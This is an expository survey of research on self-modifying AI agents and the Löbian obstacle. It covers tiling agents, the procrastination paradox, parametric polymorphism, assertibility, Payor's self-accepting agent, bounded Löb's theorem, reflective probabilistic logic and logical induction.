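Another commenter pointed out that human predictions often fail, and that self-modification makes failures more serious. A person can mispredict how they will act in one situation and still be roughly right on average. But an agent that changes its decision procedure affects every later decision, so it needs much more reliable predictions.

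Fallenstein then proposed a test case in which a computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain tries to become superintelligent, while preserving its values, by making billions of mostly small changes to itself. It uses careful but imperfect human reasoning to decide which changes are safe. She expected the emulation to stop working or end up with very different values, unless it realized that it could not be confident enough in each change and made far fewer than a billion. The only way she knew for a human to become that confident was to use formally verified proofs. She said a convincing argument to the contrary would change her view of how much the obstacles from logic matter in practice.

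Steinhardt didn't think this captured their main disagreement. He complained that MIRI's argument was very abstract and lacked concrete examples, while his own experience with AI and program verification had led him to the opposite view. Fallenstein clarified that she didn't think ordinary human reasoning runs into Löb's theorem, but she thought it was too unreliable for the job. She asked whether Steinhardt believed that some other form of reasoning, closer to human thought than to formal logic, could avoid the theorem and still be safe enough. He said this was essentially right, with some qualifications.

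Neither of them could give an example of such reasoning or show that it was impossible. Fallenstein's case for proofs depends heavily on the emulation making billions of changes. If it made only 1,000 irreversible changes, a 99% chance of success would require a risk of about 1 in 100,000 per change, which is demanding but a million times less strict than her figure. Her second outcome, in which the emulation stops early, also isn't a safety failure, though the emulation would give up some of the intelligence it wanted. And if Steinhardt was right that reasoning can be safe without proofs, the designers of a self-modifying agent would still have to find out whether their agent reasons that way about its successors.

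## Trust by formal proof and the obstacle from Löb's theorem

An agent could reach the confidence Fallenstein asks for if it rewrote itself only when it had a formal proof that the rewrite was an improvement. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described such a design in 2003 and called it the Gödel machine. One part of the machine's program deals with the outside world, while another searches for proofs from axioms about the machine's hardware, code and environment and the value of different outcomes. If the search finds a proof that switching immediately to a new program has a higher expected value than continuing to search, the machine switches. The new program can replace any part of the old one, including the part that searches for proofs.

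The proof has to compare switching now with searching further, because a machine that waits might find a better rewrite. The value of a new program also depends on the rewrites it will make later, which it will base on proofs it finds itself. To approve the new program, the machine therefore has to work out whether acting on another prover's proofs leads to good results.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied this step on its own. They looked for agents that would approve building very similar agents with similar goals, which would then do the same. They called these tiling agents because the design repeats like a pattern of tiles. An agent's properties tile if they persist through self-modification because the agent does not want to change them. The most straightforward agent of this kind ran into a difficulty they named the Löbian obstacle.

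### What a parent has to prove

Suppose a parent agent runs a boiler and must keep the pressure below a limit. It takes an action b only if it finds a proof of OK(b), the statement that b keeps the pressure below the limit. If it finds no such proof for any action, it shuts the boiler down, which is always safe. All its proofs are in a fixed system T, which contains enough arithmetic to express statements about programs and about T's own proofs. The parent considers handing control of the boiler to a successor that uses the same rule and the same T but searches for proofs a thousand times faster.

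The parent can read the rule in the successor's code, so it can prove that the successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is OK. It still needs to show that the action really will be OK. Logicians write □A for "T proves A", and in this notation the parent needs

□OK(b) → OK(b)

for every action b that the successor might take. A proof system is sound if whatever it proves is true, so each of these statements is one instance of the soundness of T. The designers presumably believe all of them, or they would not have given the parent T. But the parent has to prove them within T before it can act on them.

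### Löb's theorem

In 1955, the logician Martin Löb published the theorem behind the five-and-ten problem. It applies to exactly these statements and shows that if T proves □C → C for some sentence C, then T proves C.

The proof relies on three facts about provability:

- If T proves A, then T proves □A, because checking a finite proof is a calculation that T can reproduce.
- T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B), because one can join a proof of A → B to a proof of A.
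- T proves □A → □□A, because T can carry out the reasoning behind the first fact.

The proof also needs a self-referring sentence L that T proves equivalent to □L → C. In words, L is the sentence "if T proves this sentence, then C". Gödel's method for constructing self-referring sentences produces such an L for any C. Now assume that T proves □C → C.

1. T proves L → (□L → C), since the two sides are equivalent.
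2. By the first two facts, T proves □L → □(□L → C), and therefore □L → (□□L → □C).
3. By the third fact, T proves □L → □□L. Combining this with step 2, T proves □L → □C.
4. By assumption, T proves □C → C, so T proves □L → C.
5. This last sentence is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
6. By the first fact, T proves □L, and step 4 then gives C.

If C is 0 = 1, then □C → C amounts to the claim that T is consistent. Löb's theorem then implies that T can prove its own consistency only if it also proves 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

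For the boiler, the theorem means that T proves □OK(b) → OK(b) only for actions that T already proves to be OK. Let b be the action of welding the safety valve shut, and suppose T proves that b is not OK. If T could prove that every action it proves to be OK is OK, it could prove □OK(b) → OK(b) for this b. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that b is OK, so T would be inconsistent.

The parent can still approve the successor if it has itself verified that each of the successor's possible actions is acceptable, or if it can rule out the bad ones in some other way. But a parent that has to verify every action in advance would reject even an exact copy of itself, and it gains little from a faster successor. By the Vingean principle, it cannot verify every action of a smarter successor in advance.

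The same problem arises without self-modification. *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that is permitted to perform a certain action once it has verified a sentence A. It builds an assistant to look for proofs in the same system, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine can't conclude from this that A is true. It has to get the proof and check it line by line, even though it already knows the check will succeed. Even when the machine itself has a short proof that a proof of A exists, it can't conclude A from that, and the proof of A may be too long for it to write out.

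Letting the machine act on □A as well as on A easily fixes these two cases. Weaver gives two more that this does not fix. The machine might prove "A or □A" without being able to prove either A or □A on its own. Or it might need A(n) to hold for every number n before it acts, and be able to prove that T proves each A(n) but not that every A(n) holds.

No consistent system of this kind can always close the second gap. T can prove that, for every n, T proves the sentence "n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1". This is because if n does not encode such a proof, a finite check shows it, and if n does, T is inconsistent and proves everything. If T could then infer "no n encodes a proof of 0 = 1", it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out if T is consistent.

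Ignoring every mention of provability doesn't work either. Standard arithmetic proves that if it proves its own consistency, then it is inconsistent. Deleting the references to provability from this true sentence leaves "if arithmetic is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

### The button that nobody presses

Löb's theorem implies that the system becomes inconsistent if we give the agent the missing trust as an extra rule. This rule would let the agent infer A whenever it knows that an agent with the same rules has proved A. The procrastination paradox, which Yudkowsky described in 2013, makes the problem easier to see.

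Suppose a series of agents has the goal that one of them presses a button, with no deadline. A new agent takes over each day and presses the button immediately unless it can prove that a later agent will. The first agent reasons that the second will either press the button or have proved that a later agent will. Since the first agent trusts that proof, it concludes that someone will press the button in either case, and leaves it alone. Every later agent reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

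A deadline would make the reasoning correct. If the third agent knows it is the last, it has to press the button, so the second agent can safely leave the button to the third, and the first can rely on both. Without a deadline, each agent is confident only because the next one will be, and none of this confidence depends on anyone pressing the button.

The paradox shows that an agent that trusted its equals without limit would make a real mistake, so a good solution to the Löbian obstacle has to allow some trust but not too much. Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't automatically help, since a similar failure can occur in probabilistic logic.

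### Weaker systems for later agents

The simplest restriction is to let each agent trust only provers weaker than itself. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic. T₁ extends T₀ with axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, and T₂ extends T₁ with the corresponding axioms about T₁. This is compatible with Löb's theorem because none of these systems has axioms about its own soundness.

| Agent | Proof system | Successor it can approve |
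|---|---|---|
| First | T₂ | one that uses T₁ |
| Second | T₁ | one that uses T₀ |
| Third | T₀ | none that uses T₀ |

The first agent can prove that the second will act only on proofs in T₁. Its own axioms include the soundness of T₁, so it approves the second agent. This approval also covers the second agent's choice of successor, because the second agent needs a proof before it can build the third. The second agent then approves the third in the same way. The third has no axioms about the soundness of T₀, so it can't approve a fourth agent that uses T₀, even one identical to itself.

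With this method, the designers have to decide the number of generations in advance. The billions of rewrites that Fallenstein imagined would require a tower of billions of systems. Each successor can also prove less than its parent, although self-modification is meant to make agents more capable. The lost theorems may rarely matter for running a boiler, but the agents lose the ability to approve successors, which they need to keep improving.

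### Trust that steps down by one

Fallenstein's method, called parametric polymorphism, lets all the agents use the same system. The system adds a symbol κ, which stands for a whole number that the axioms do not specify, so any proof about κ has to work whatever the number is. New axioms allow a limited form of trust. If κ is greater than 0 and T proves a statement about κ, an agent can conclude that the statement is true of κ − 1.

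For the boiler, each agent now acts only on a proof that the pressure will stay below the limit for the next κ steps. A parent can prove this when handing over to a successor. If κ is 0, there are no steps to check. If κ is greater than 0, the successor will either shut the boiler down, which is safe, or act on a proof that the pressure will stay below the limit for κ steps after it takes over. The new axioms then let the parent conclude that the pressure will stay below the limit for κ − 1 steps after the handover. The parent checks the present step directly, which completes the proof for κ steps. The successor can use the same argument for the next agent, so the chain can continue indefinitely.

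The designers can check by ordinary induction that this system is sound if its arithmetic is. When κ is 0, the new axioms permit no conclusions. If everything T proves is true when κ is 5, then the new axioms are true when κ is 6, and so is everything T proves from them. The same step works from any number to the next. The designers therefore know that the pressure will stay below the limit for any number of steps.

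The agents themselves can't prove this. They can't even prove that κ is greater than 0, because the new axioms would then let them prove that T is consistent. This limit prevents the procrastination paradox. An agent can leave the button alone only if it proves that someone will press it within κ steps. It can't prove that, because the claim is false if κ is 0, so it presses the button itself. But it would also refuse to leave the button to a successor that was certain to press it tomorrow. The method is better suited to preventing something at every step than to getting something done eventually.

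Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented a related idea in 2015 in HOL4, a program for constructing and checking proofs in higher-order logic (HOL). For a given statement, their tools produce a proof that if HOL proves the statement, then it is true. Löb's theorem rules this out in general using only HOL's usual axioms, so they added an assumption from set theory that an extremely large infinite set, known as a large cardinal, exists. With this assumption, they could construct a model of HOL inside HOL, which is a collection of mathematical objects that satisfies all of HOL's axioms. Anything HOL proves is true in the model, and the tools ensure that the statement means the same thing inside the model and outside it.

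The prover that Fallenstein and Kumar can trust this way lacks the extra assumption, so a stronger system is again trusting a weaker one. To handle systems that replace themselves repeatedly, they assumed an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals and used a method similar to the one with κ. Their work shows that software can carry out this kind of reasoning in a real theorem prover, but it does not include an agent that decides whether to build a successor.

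### Acting on what is assertible

Weaver leaves the proof system's strength alone and changes what the machine needs to establish before it acts. He calls a sentence assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it. His system adds this notion to arithmetic, with axioms that include the following:

- If A, then A is assertible.
- If A(n) is assertible for each n, then "A(n) holds for every n" is assertible.
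- If A → B and A are both assertible, then B is assertible.

He leaves out the converse of the first axiom, so one cannot in general infer A from "A is assertible". He adds an axiom stating that the system's main axioms are themselves assertible. The system can then show that each line of any of its own proofs is assertible, so it proves, in a single statement, that all its theorems are assertible. It also proves that its own consistency is assertible.

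This resolves the two cases the easy repair did not cover. Suppose the machine has proved "A or □A". If A is true, then A is assertible by the first axiom. If the system proves A, then A is assertible because all theorems are. The machine can therefore prove that A is assertible. If the machine has instead proved that the system proves each A(n), then each A(n) is assertible, and the general claim is assertible by the second axiom. We only need to let the machine act when it has proved that the relevant sentence is assertible.

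Acting on this basis is safe if the original axioms are true. Weaver proves that the extended system will then never prove a false sentence of arithmetic, or prove that one is assertible. But the machine cannot infer that a sentence is true from its being assertible, so its designers must supply the rule for acting.

The system also has to give up the law of excluded middle, the principle that every sentence is either true or false, for sentences about assertibility. Let M be the sentence "M is not assertible". If M were true, the first axiom would make it assertible, which contradicts M, so the system proves that M is false. Suppose the system could also infer the truth of a sentence from its assertibility. Then, since M is false, M would not be assertible, which is M itself, so M would be both true and false. Weaver shows that the law of excluded middle leads to a similar problem.

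A chain of successors creates a further difficulty. If a successor acts only on proofs that its actions are assertibly OK, the parent can prove only that it is assertible that those actions are assertibly OK. The axioms provide no general way to remove the extra layer of assertibility. Weaver's safety result holds for any number of layers, so the designers could allow earlier agents to act on proofs with more layers, but they would then have to keep track of generations again.

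### Payor's agent that accepts itself

A much simpler construction lets an agent approve its own copy without an extra symbol or a new logic. *Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) considers a program that is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program, whose code it is given, as its successor. The program should accept the chocolate and a broad range of successors, but every program in every chain of successors must also accept the chocolate.

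Payor first calls a program good if it accepts the chocolate and accepts only good successors. (To avoid circularity, he defines this formally in terms of finite chains of successors.) He then considers a program that accepts the chocolate, and accepts a successor Y whenever T proves that Y is good. For this program to accept a copy of itself, T has to prove that the program is good, which means proving

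□good(Y) → good(Y)

for every Y. This fails for the same reason as before. If Y is a program that refuses chocolate, T proves that Y is not good, but by Löb's theorem it would also prove that Y is good.

Payor then changes the definition. A program is now good if it accepts the chocolate and if T *proves* that each successor it accepts is good in this new sense. The program again accepts Y whenever T proves that Y is good, using the new definition. To accept a copy of itself, it needs a proof of

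□good(Y) → □good(Y)

for every Y. The two sides are identical, so this is trivially true, and the program accepts its copy.

The first definition requires the program to prove in advance that all later proofs about successors will be correct, while the second only requires it to prove that each successor it accepts will come with a proof. Anyone who trusts T, including the program's designers, can then complete the argument, although the program itself cannot. The first program accepts the chocolate, and T proves that the next program is good. If T is sound, the next program is good, so it accepts the chocolate too, and the same argument applies to each later program in the chain.

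The new program accepts every successor that the first one would have accepted, and it also accepts the first program. One commenter worried that the self-referential definition might have several solutions, and that programs using different solutions would then reject each other. He withdrew the objection after noticing that Löb's theorem makes all the solutions provably equivalent. The new program still rejects a successor that searches for a proof that a proof of goodness exists, although anyone who trusts T would consider that successor harmless.

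Payor calls the result brittle and points out that someone proposed the idea 13 years earlier. The result works because he could add a reference to provability exactly where the successor searches for a proof. He would prefer a general theory that implies this adjustment.

The construction also depends on each program achieving the goal itself by accepting the chocolate. Suppose the goal is instead to get the button pressed, and call an agent good if it either presses the button or hands over to a successor that T proves is good. Consider an agent that hands over to its copy if T proves that the copy is good, and otherwise presses the button. It meets this definition in both cases, and T can easily prove this. The agent therefore always hands over, and nobody presses the button.

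### Provers with limited proof length

Löb's theorem is about proofs of any length. A real program has to stop searching for a proof at some point, but it still faces the obstacle, because a version of the theorem holds for limited provers. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove this version in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, based on earlier work by Andrew Critch. Write □ₖA for "A has a proof in T of at most k symbols", and let A(k) be a statement that may mention the limit k. If T proves that □ₖA(k) → A(k) for every k above some number, then A(k) has a proof of at most k symbols for all sufficiently large k.

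Duclaux and colleagues apply this to programs that read each other's code before playing the prisoner's dilemma. One program cooperates only if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent will cooperate with it. For large k, this program cooperates with a copy of itself, even though there seems to be an endless regress in which each copy must first prove that the other will cooperate. This follows from the theorem, whose condition is met because the program will cooperate with its copy if there is a short enough proof that it does.

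The theorem helps two equal provers reach a good outcome in this game, but it has the opposite effect for the parent with the boiler. Suppose T could prove, for all large k, that if there is a proof of at most k symbols that welding the valve shut is OK, then welding it shut is OK. By the theorem, such a proof would exist. Limiting the length of proofs therefore doesn't allow a parent to trust all provers like itself.

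A limit on proof length may allow a parent to trust a successor that has a smaller limit instead of weaker axioms. For any fixed n, T can prove that none of its proofs of at most n symbols leads to a contradiction, since there are only finitely many such proofs to check. According to Duclaux and colleagues, proving this takes at least n to the power ε symbols, for some ε greater than 0. Whether a proof of about n symbols exists is an open question. If it does, a parent might need only slightly more capacity than its successor.

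Proving that a search will fail can also require a longer proof than any the search covers. Suppose a program looks for a proof of at most k symbols that it will output D, and outputs C if it finds one and D otherwise. No such proof can exist, because the program would find it and output C, which would make the proof wrong. The search therefore fails, and the program outputs D. But no proof of at most k symbols can show this, because the search would have found it. A parent faces this problem if it relies on its successor to keep the boiler running unless the successor finds a proof of danger, because the parent then has to prove that the successor's search will fail.

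Duclaux and colleagues checked their results with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The hardest part was showing that T can check its own proofs without the checks becoming too long. Critch had assumed that T can verify a proof of length ℓ with another proof whose length grows only in proportion to ℓ. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16 in ℓ, which is still enough for the theorem. This part took about 96,000 of the project's 159,000 lines.

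AI agents wrote most of those lines in about two months, and Lean checked every step. This gives some support to Fallenstein's conjecture about machine-written proofs. But the theorems were about small, precisely defined programs, and humans had designed the definitions and theorem statements. Proving that all the parts of a general AI system work as intended would be much harder.

### Proof as a model of confident reasoning

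MIRI does not expect real agents to act on proofs alone, but proof is a useful model of confident reasoning because its assumptions are explicit. The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referring sentence and three facts about provability, so we can tell which other kinds of reasoning will have the same problem and which assumptions someone might drop to avoid it.

In the discussion of Payor's result, a commenter asked whether it would help to accept a small risk at each generation, as long as the total stayed low. If the first handover had a 0.5% chance of failure, the second 0.25%, and so on, halving each time, the total risk would never exceed 1%. Payor agreed that we may want high probabilities instead of proofs in realistic settings, but he asked why anyone should trust that the probabilities would be sensible for the safety questions that matter. He also expected that anything achievable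 with probabilities would be achievable in logic too, once researchers had found some missing pieces. He gave no argument for this claim, which is the weaker part of his reply.

Löb's theorem restricts what an agent can prove about its own proof system, but it does not directly rule out an agent being 99.9% confident that its successor's proofs are correct. If agents can reasonably reach such confidence, the Löbian obstacle may be a feature of the model that real agents never encounter. But if an agent's only reason for its confidence is that its successor will be equally confident, it is making the same mistake as the agents with the button.

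## Probabilities over logical sentences and statements about oneself

A parent that cannot prove its successor's proofs correct might still consider them very likely to be correct. Probabilities also suit most questions about programs better than proofs do. An agent that acts only on proofs has to treat all unproved claims alike, while one that uses probabilities can tell a 1% risk from a 20% risk and weigh it against the benefits. Paul Christiano hoped that probabilities would also solve the problem of self-reference. A consistent proof system cannot prove that everything it proves is true, but a system that assigns probabilities might be able to describe its own probabilities accurately.

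### Spreading belief over complete theories

The classical account of probabilities for sentences goes back to the logicians Jerzy Łoś in the 1950s and Haim Gaifman in the 1960s. A theory is complete if, for every sentence of a language, it contains either the sentence or its negation. It is consistent if no contradiction follows from it. A coherent reasoner spreads a total weight of 1 over the complete consistent theories, and its probability for a sentence is the total weight of the theories that contain that sentence.

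Let A be the sentence "the program never exceeds its memory limit" and B be the sentence "the program answers every request". If these were the only basic sentences in the language, there would be four complete theories.

| Theory | Weight |
|---|---|
| A and B are both true | 0.6 |
| A is true and B is false | 0.2 |
| A is false and B is true | 0.1 |
| A and B are both false | 0.1 |

The probability of A is then 0.8, that of B is 0.7, and that of "A and B" is 0.6. The first two numbers limit the third but do not determine it. *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability* (Hosni and Landes, 2023) gives the general bounds. If A has probability x and B has probability y, "A and B" can have any probability from max(0, x + y − 1) to min(x, y), here 0.5 to 0.7. A reasoner that gave "A and B" a probability of 0.4 would need a weight of 0.4 for A without B and 0.3 for B without A. These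 three weights add up to 1.1, so the weight for "neither" would have to be −0.1.

Suppose the reasoner discovers that A implies B. The second theory in the table is then inconsistent, so the reasoner discards it and divides the other weights by 0.8 to make them add up to 1 again. The probability of A falls to 0.75, and that of B rises to 0.875.

A logically omniscient reasoner would never have given the second theory any weight. A bounded reasoner has to start with some weight on inconsistent theories and remove it as it finds contradictions. A thorough search will eventually find any contradiction that exists, but if it has found none so far, the reasoner generally cannot tell whether the theory is consistent or the search was too short. According to *Is logic epistemically appropriate?*, every computable distribution gives the consistent theories a total weight of zero. Some of a reasoner's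 beliefs will therefore always have consequences it has not noticed, but it does not have to believe contradictions that it recognizes.

### A prior built from random sentences

A reasoner also needs starting weights, which come from a prior over logical sentences, or logical prior. *Logical Prior Probability* (Demski, 2012) defines one with a random process. A simple grammar generates sentences by choosing each symbol with a fixed probability. The process adds these sentences to a theory one at a time, but discards any that contradict the theory so far. It continues forever, and the prior probability of a sentence is the chance that it eventually enters the theory. A provable sentence has probability 1, because it never contradicts the theory and the grammar must eventually generate it. Short theories are more probable than long ones.

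For a small example, suppose the grammar produces only A, B and their negations, each with probability 1/4, and A implies B.

- If A comes first, B must follow.
- If "not A" comes first, B and "not B" are equally likely to follow.
- If B comes first, A and "not A" are equally likely to follow.
- If "not B" comes first, "not A" must follow.

The probability of A is therefore 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8, and the probability of B is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/4 = 5/8. The grammar treats A and B alike, so the difference comes entirely from the logical relation between them.

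No program can run this process exactly, because it would have to detect every contradiction. Demski approximates it with a program that repeatedly builds random theories. After adding each sentence, the program searches for a contradiction for a limited time and removes the sentence if it finds one. It continues until the theory contains either the sentence in question or its negation, records which one, and starts again with a longer time limit. In the example, until the program finds that A implies B, it gives each of them a probability of 1/2, and about an eighth of its theories contain the impossible combination of A and "not B". As the searches get longer, the frequencies in the new theories approach 3/8 and 5/8. Demski proves that the estimates always converge to the prior, but the program generally cannot determine how close they are.

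A parent with limited time would have to use the unfinished estimates. Demski points out that the program treats a claim whose proof is too long to find just like a claim with no proof, and estimates its probability from how well it fits the evidence. The probability of a general law therefore tends to rise as the program confirms more instances. But it need not approach 1, and the theorem by Sawin and Demski limits how far any computable process could correct this.

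The prior also handles statistics poorly. Suppose a parent learns that 90% of a thousand similar designs work, but not which ones. It should then give each design about a 90% probability of working, unless it knows something that sets the design apart. In a workshop report for MIRI, Jeremy Hahn made this a condition for a good logical prior and reported that the priors of Demski and Hutter do not meet it. This is a serious defect for choosing successors, because a record of similar designs may be the best evidence the parent has about a program it cannot fully analyse.

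### Knowing one's own probabilities

If a parent builds a copy of itself, the copy will assign probabilities in the same way, so the parent needs beliefs about its own probabilities to predict what the copy will believe. Its language then needs a symbol for those probabilities. Alfred Tarski proved in 1936 that a similar symbol for truth leads to contradiction. A language that could define its own truth would contain the sentence "this sentence is not true", which would be true if and only if it was not true.

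Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way to avoid this with probabilities, which MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes as a loophole in Tarski's theorem. They require the reasoner to satisfy a reflection principle. For every sentence φ and all numbers a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P("φ") < b) = 1.

P(φ) is the probability that the reasoner assigns to φ, and P("φ") is the expression for that probability in the reasoner's own language. For example, if the reasoner assigns φ a probability of 70%, the reasoner is certain that this probability lies between 69% and 71%, and also between 69.99% and 70.01%, but need not be certain that it is exactly 70%.

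To see why the principle leaves this gap, let G be the sentence "my probability for G is below 1/2".

- Suppose P(G) is below 1/2. By the reflection principle, the reasoner is certain that it is below 1/2. G states exactly this, so P(G) = 1, which is a contradiction.
- Suppose P(G) is above 1/2. The reasoner is then certain that it is above 1/2, and therefore that G is false. So P(G) = 0, which is also a contradiction.
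- Suppose P(G) is exactly 1/2. The reasoner is certain that its probability lies between 0.49 and 0.51, and within every smaller open interval around 1/2. None of these intervals settles whether the probability is below 1/2, so there is no contradiction.

The reasoner therefore assigns a 50% chance that its probability for G is very slightly below 1/2, and a 50% chance that it is 1/2 or very slightly above. If the principle also required certainty about exact values, the reasoner would be certain that P(G) = 1/2 and hence that G is false, and the contradiction would return.

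The remaining errors are extremely small, but they can occur even when the reasoner is certain. Let M be the sentence "my probability for M is below 1". If P(M) were below 1, the reasoner would be certain of this, which would make P(M) equal to 1. So P(M) = 1, and M is false although the reasoner is certain of it. Logicians face a related choice between theories of truth. *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (2022) describes one without Factivity, the principle that whatever counts as true is the case, and one without Necessitation, the rule that whatever one has proved counts as true.

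### Why such a reasoner exists but no program can be one

Christiano and his co-authors use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that a coherent assignment can satisfy the reflection principle. For each assignment P, they consider the set of coherent assignments that give probability 1 to P's values lying in the right intervals. A fixed point is an assignment that belongs to its own set, so it gives probability 1 to its own values lying in the right intervals.

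For example, if we start from an assignment with P(G) = 0.3, every assignment in its set gives probability 1 to the statement that the probability of G is near 0.3, and therefore to G itself. If we start from 0.7, every assignment in the set gives G probability 0. In both cases, the starting probability of G differs from the one it leads to. But if we start from 0.5, the assignments in the set can give G any probability from 0 to 1, including 0.5. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that some assignment matches a member of its own set on all sentences at once. The theorem applies because each set is non-empty and closed, and because any mixture of two assignments in a set also belongs to the set.

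The theorem gives no way to find the fixed point, and no program could compute it. A coherent assignment gives every theorem probability 1 and every refutable sentence probability 0. A program that could approximate these probabilities could therefore separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which no program can do for a language that can describe programs. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the post in which Yudkowsky presented the result, therefore does not claim that the result resolves the Löbian obstacle. Resolving the obstacle would require finding a computable version and showing that a self-modifying agent could use it.

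There can also be many fixed points, and some of them lead to bad decisions. A commenter on the post considered an agent that chooses between a guaranteed $5 and a gamble that pays $10 unless a particular sentence is true. The sentence is like G but has a threshold of 10%, so its probability is 10% and the gamble is worth $9. Yet there is apparently a probability assignment that satisfies the reflection principle and under which the agent always takes the $5. The agent is almost certain that it will not gamble, and the principle does not constrain what it believes would follow if it did. It can therefore assign a probability above 50% to the sentence being true given that it gambles, which makes the gamble look worth less than $5.

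### Löb's theorem with a margin of error

In April 2013, Stuart Armstrong, a MIRI workshop participant, examined whether Löb's theorem still holds for a reasoner of this kind. He replaced "the system proves A" with "my probability for A is at least 1 − a", where a is a number below 1. If the theorem held, a system that proved "if my probability for C is at least 1 − a, then C" would also prove C.

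The usual proof relies on the fact that if T proves A, then T proves that it proves A. In the probabilistic version, each use of this step slightly weakens the bound. If the reasoner's probability for A is at least 99%, it can be almost certain only that this probability is at least some number slightly below 99%, because the reflection principle covers only open intervals.

This loss stops the proof. Let L be the sentence "if my probability for L is at least 99%, then C". The first steps still work, but they show only that C follows if the reasoner's probability for L is at least, say, 99.1%. To prove L, the reasoner would have to derive C from the weaker assumption that this probability is at least 99%. The reasoner can make the gap between the two thresholds arbitrarily small, but not zero.

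Another proof might still have worked, so Armstrong also gave a counterexample. A reasoner can prove that 0 = 1 is false, so it can prove that its probability for "0 = 1 is false" is at least 99%. If it knows that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, it can also prove that its probability for 0 = 1 is at most 1%. It can then prove the sentence "if my probability for 0 = 1 is at least 50%, then 0 = 1", because it can disprove the first half. If Löb's theorem held for this reasoner, the reasoner could prove 0 = 1.

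This improves on the proof-based agent. T cannot prove that it will never prove 0 = 1, but the probabilistic reasoner knows that it does not believe 0 = 1. In the boiler example, a parent that has proved that welding the safety valve shut is not OK can also prove that an identical successor will assign a very low probability to "welding it shut is OK".

Armstrong's counterexample supports a narrower conclusion than his view that no serious problem remains for identical probabilistic systems that trust each other to within an arbitrarily small margin. The reasoner can prove that if it believed 0 = 1, the belief would be correct, but only because it already knows that it has no such belief. A parent, however, needs to trust its successor about actions the parent has not judged, and about all of them at once.

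A coherent reasoner that satisfies the reflection principle cannot trust even its own probabilities in this general way. Let R be the sentence "my probabilities are coherent and satisfy the reflection principle for every sentence". Suppose the reasoner gives R a probability r above 0, and let H be the sentence "if R is true, then my probability for H is below 1".

1. In any theory in which R is true, the probability of H must be 1. If it were below 1, the reflection principle would make it certain that it was below 1. H follows from this, so H would have probability 1 after all.
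2. H is therefore false wherever R is true. Wherever R is false, H is trivially true. So the reasoner's probability for H is 1 − r.
3. Since 1 − r is less than 1 − r/2, the reflection principle makes the reasoner certain that its probability for H is below 1 − r/2.
4. But by the first step, the reasoner gives at least probability r to the claim that its probability for H is 1, which is a contradiction.

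The reasoner must therefore give R probability 0, even though R is true of it. It can be certain of the reflection principle for each particular sentence and interval, if we allow a small margin of error, but it has to reject the general statement.

### Procrastination without proofs

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) reports that the procrastination paradox also occurs in Christiano's system. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) refers to Fallenstein's short technical report on the subject, *Procrastination in probabilistic logic*.

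A simple version of the problem assumes only coherence and the reflection principle. Suppose an endless series of agents all use the same probabilities, and each one presses the button only if it is less than 99% sure that a later agent will. Could the fifth agent be less than 99% sure that a later agent will press it?

If the fifth agent were less than 99% sure that a later agent will press the button, the sixth would be too, because any press after the sixth agent's turn also comes after the fifth's. By the reflection principle, the agents would be certain that the sixth is less than 99% sure, and hence certain that it will press the button. But the sixth agent comes after the fifth, so the fifth would be 100% sure that a later agent will press the button, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument applies to every agent, so each is at least 99% sure that a later one will press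 the button, and none ever does.

If the agents are more than 99% sure, they are also certain of each particular agent that it will not press the button. These beliefs are coherent, because no finite number of claims about particular agents contradicts "some agent presses the button". They are compatible only with theories in which the press happens on a day whose number is larger than every ordinary whole number. The Gaifman condition would rule these beliefs out, because it requires "some agent presses the button" to have probability 0 if each particular press does.

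Numbers larger than every ordinary number also arise with proof-based agents. In a report on a December 2013 workshop for MIRI, Yudkowsky describes a theorem about an endless series of proof systems, each of which extends ordinary arithmetic and proves that the next one is sound. Such systems can only be true of structures that contain these larger numbers.

*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* finds a similar failure in reflective oracles, which are derived from Christiano's logic. A reflective oracle answers questions about the outputs of programs that can themselves consult the oracle. In this version of the paradox, the oracle has to give probability 1 to the button eventually being pressed, but it can consistently predict that no individual agent will press it.

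Fallenstein and Soares cite the failure of Christiano's system as a reason to expect many lessons from their proof-based model to apply to other kinds of reasoning. One system's failure would be modest evidence for this, but the argument about the fifth and sixth agents covers every coherent reasoner that satisfies the reflection principle. Like the original paradox, the argument depends on the goal having no deadline.

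The barrier in Löb's theorem is therefore specific to proof, since allowing even a tiny margin of error blocks the argument. Relying on an equal's confidence is still dangerous when probabilities replace proofs, because that danger comes from self-trust.

Christiano's system also cannot represent a smarter successor. It already gives every theorem probability 1, so a successor with more computing power would have nothing to add. Describing trust in a successor that knows more requires probabilities that improve as a reasoner computes for longer, as a logical inductor's do.

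## Logical induction and trust in one's later beliefs

A reasoner whose probabilities improve with computing time still needs sensible probabilities for claims it has not yet proved or disproved. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* describes two properties these probabilities should have. First, they should respect logical relations between unsettled claims, such as claims that one program will produce two incompatible outputs. Second, they should reflect how often similar claims are true, so the reasoner should give a distant digit of π about a 10% chance of being a 7.

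An agent choosing between two sorting methods, quicksort and mergesort, needs both abilities. It could run both on its data to see which is faster, but that would defeat the purpose of choosing. It knows that quicksort is usually faster and may know other relevant facts about the data, but probability theory does not specify how to use this knowledge.

Garrabrant, Fallenstein, Demski and Soares obtained the first property with a condition they called inductive coherence. One of its requirements applies when a program can quickly list groups of three claims, with exactly one true claim in each group. The reasoner's probabilities for the three claims in a group must sum to a total that approaches 1 as the list goes on, even if the proofs are too long for the reasoner to find.

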